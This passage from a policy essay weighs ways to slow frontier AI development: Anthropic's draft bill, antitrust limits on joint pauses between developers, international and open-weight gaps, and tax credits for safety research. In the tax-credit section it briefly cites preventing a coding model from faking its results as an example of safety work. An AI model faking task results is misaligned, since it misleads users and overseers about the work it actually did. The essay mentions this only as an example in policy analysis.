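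Such a law would leave much of the careful developer's disadvantage in place. A developer that chose a strict evaluator and waited eight weeks would fall seven weeks behind one that chose a lenient evaluator and waited one week, even though both obeyed the law. Hashim also points out that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Responsible Care's outside auditors had a similar weakness, because the codes they checked contained few targets.

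Anthropic's draft could have removed some existing rules, since it would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, would override many of the same laws but sets standards for evaluators. Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better on security, escaped models and the use of AI in AI research.

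Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were so new. The November essay addresses several of the objections. It calls for licensed testers and, in passages Mowshowitz quotes, says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. But the essay is an outline, and the hardest choices, such as what evidence the government needs to block a model, will depend on the wording of a bill.

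By early December Congress had passed neither bill. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses from January.

### Agreements between developers

Developers could bind themselves without waiting for Congress. On September 29, the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

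A binding agreement might break US competition law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and weigh the benefits and harms of the rest. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause is a hard case because a court could see it as competitors agreeing to produce less.

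A pause can hurt customers. OpenAI charged 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra in November than it had for GPT-6 Astra. If the leading developers had agreed to hold back new models that autumn, their customers would probably have kept paying the old price for a weaker model.

The law applies to agreements, so a developer that pauses alone faces less legal risk. Felstead illustrates the difference with OpenAI's charter, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to building AI as capable as people. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but it would probably need the other project's consent to assist it. Similarly, Anthropic could legally postpone its next model, but it might get into legal trouble if it first asked OpenAI to match the delay.

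Even a lawful agreement may look too risky to sign. A company that loses a competition case in the United States may have to pay three times the damage, so $50 million of harm to customers could cost it $150 million, plus years of legal fees. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only models already on the market. Felstead thinks fear of regulators may explain this, though both companies also had trade secrets to protect.

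Felstead proposes four ways to make cooperation safer:

- Congress could amend a law that protects joint research. Under that law, courts must weigh a project's benefits, and successful plaintiffs recover only their actual losses. It doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead would add pauses that demonstrably reduce a risk, if they are transparent, limited in time and open to review.
- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about dangers from advanced AI, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
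- The competition authorities could restore the guidelines on cooperation between rivals that they withdrew in December 2024, and add explicit protection for safety research.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out.

The last two need no new legislation, but they would leave customers free to sue.

Legal permission for safety agreements wouldn't make developers keep them. In Choi and colleagues' model, at some levels of liability, both developers gain if both wait, but each gains more by breaking a promise to wait. Such an agreement needs inspectors and a penalty. Regular contact could also help rivals coordinate prices, which is a good reason to follow Felstead's narrow wording rather than exempt safety agreements in general.

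### Developers that the rules don't reach

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," on July 28, 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. An international effort makes sense because an American law or agreement would leave Chinese developers free to continue.

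Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported it. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, the Chinese government described such calls as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had given Beijing grounds for suspicion by writing in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and by combining his call for cooperation with continued controls on exports to China. But the reaction doesn't show that China would refuse every limit. Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

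President Trump also objected, saying that a slowdown would let China catch up. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same.

For a rough test of Trump's objection, suppose American developers produce a much stronger model twice a year and wait 60 to 90 days each time. If each new model makes researchers 20% faster, the developers lose 20 to 30 days of research a year. If it doubles researchers' speed, they lose 60 to 90 days, a third to a half of a six-month lead. Chinese developers might also slow down, to the extent that they learn from American models. Amodei wants tighter export controls to protect the lead. According to Parekh, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued the opposite all year.

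Open-weight models are harder to regulate because a government can impose rules on a developer before it publishes a model's weights but can't recall the copies afterwards. It can still regulate the firms that build products on them. The FDA holds medical devices to the same standard wherever the maker is based, and a government could do the same for a hospital's AI system, requiring it to pass the same tests whether the underlying model came from Anthropic or Moonshot. This would remove the price advantage of a carelessly built model in legitimate products. It wouldn't stop criminals from running the model on their own computers, and strict rules for hosted models could give them more reason to do so.

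### Paying for safety with tax credits

A government that can't impose rules on foreign developers can still make safety cheaper for domestic ones. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, argue that AI developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe, because they keep the rewards while society bears the gravest risks. They propose three tax measures: a credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work.

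A hypothetical 30% tax credit would reduce the net cost of $100 million of safety research to $70 million, with taxpayers covering the rest. Research into more powerful AI would cost the same as before, so the credit would not put American developers at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

A research tax credit wouldn't cover the cost of a six-week delay or replace the customers who leave over false positives. It could reduce those costs indirectly, since research made Anthropic's classifiers much cheaper to run. The credit would do little for a start-up that makes no profit and so owes no tax, unless the government paid it in cash.

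Subsidizing customers who choose safe models would address lost sales more directly. If a product team spends $1 million a year on a model and gets 10% back for choosing a safe one, it may put up with some extra refusals. But somebody has to decide which models are safe, and a developer could get its model approved by doing well on a test that misses the real dangers.

Firms also have a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety research. Chen and colleagues (2021) studied Chinese companies that could get a large tax cut by spending enough on research, and estimated that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the research spending they reported. Safety research would be even harder to define. For example, preventing a coding model from faking its results is safety work, but it also improves the product. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on safety research and $2 billion on other research,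 and gets a 30% credit for the safety research. If it relabels 5% of the other research as safety work, its credit doubles from $30 million to $60 million without it doing any more safety research.

A narrow tax credit would be harder to abuse than a broad one. The government could limit it to work that leaves independent evidence, such as tests by licensed outside evaluators, whose invoices tax officials could check. It could also require developers to publish the methods that the credit funds. Rivals could then use them, which is a better reason for public funding than lowering one company's costs. Some work would be unsuitable for publication, because a detailed account of how to get around a safeguard could help attackers. Paying only for increases in safety spending would avoid subsidising work that developers already do, but they could still create an apparent increase by relabelling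 other spending as safety work.

Amodei's waiting period would have the same problem if it exempted safety research, as Anthropic's does. A developer could use its new model for work that it called safety research but that also made the next model more capable. Evaluators inside the company might notice, because they could look at the experiments as well as the accounts.
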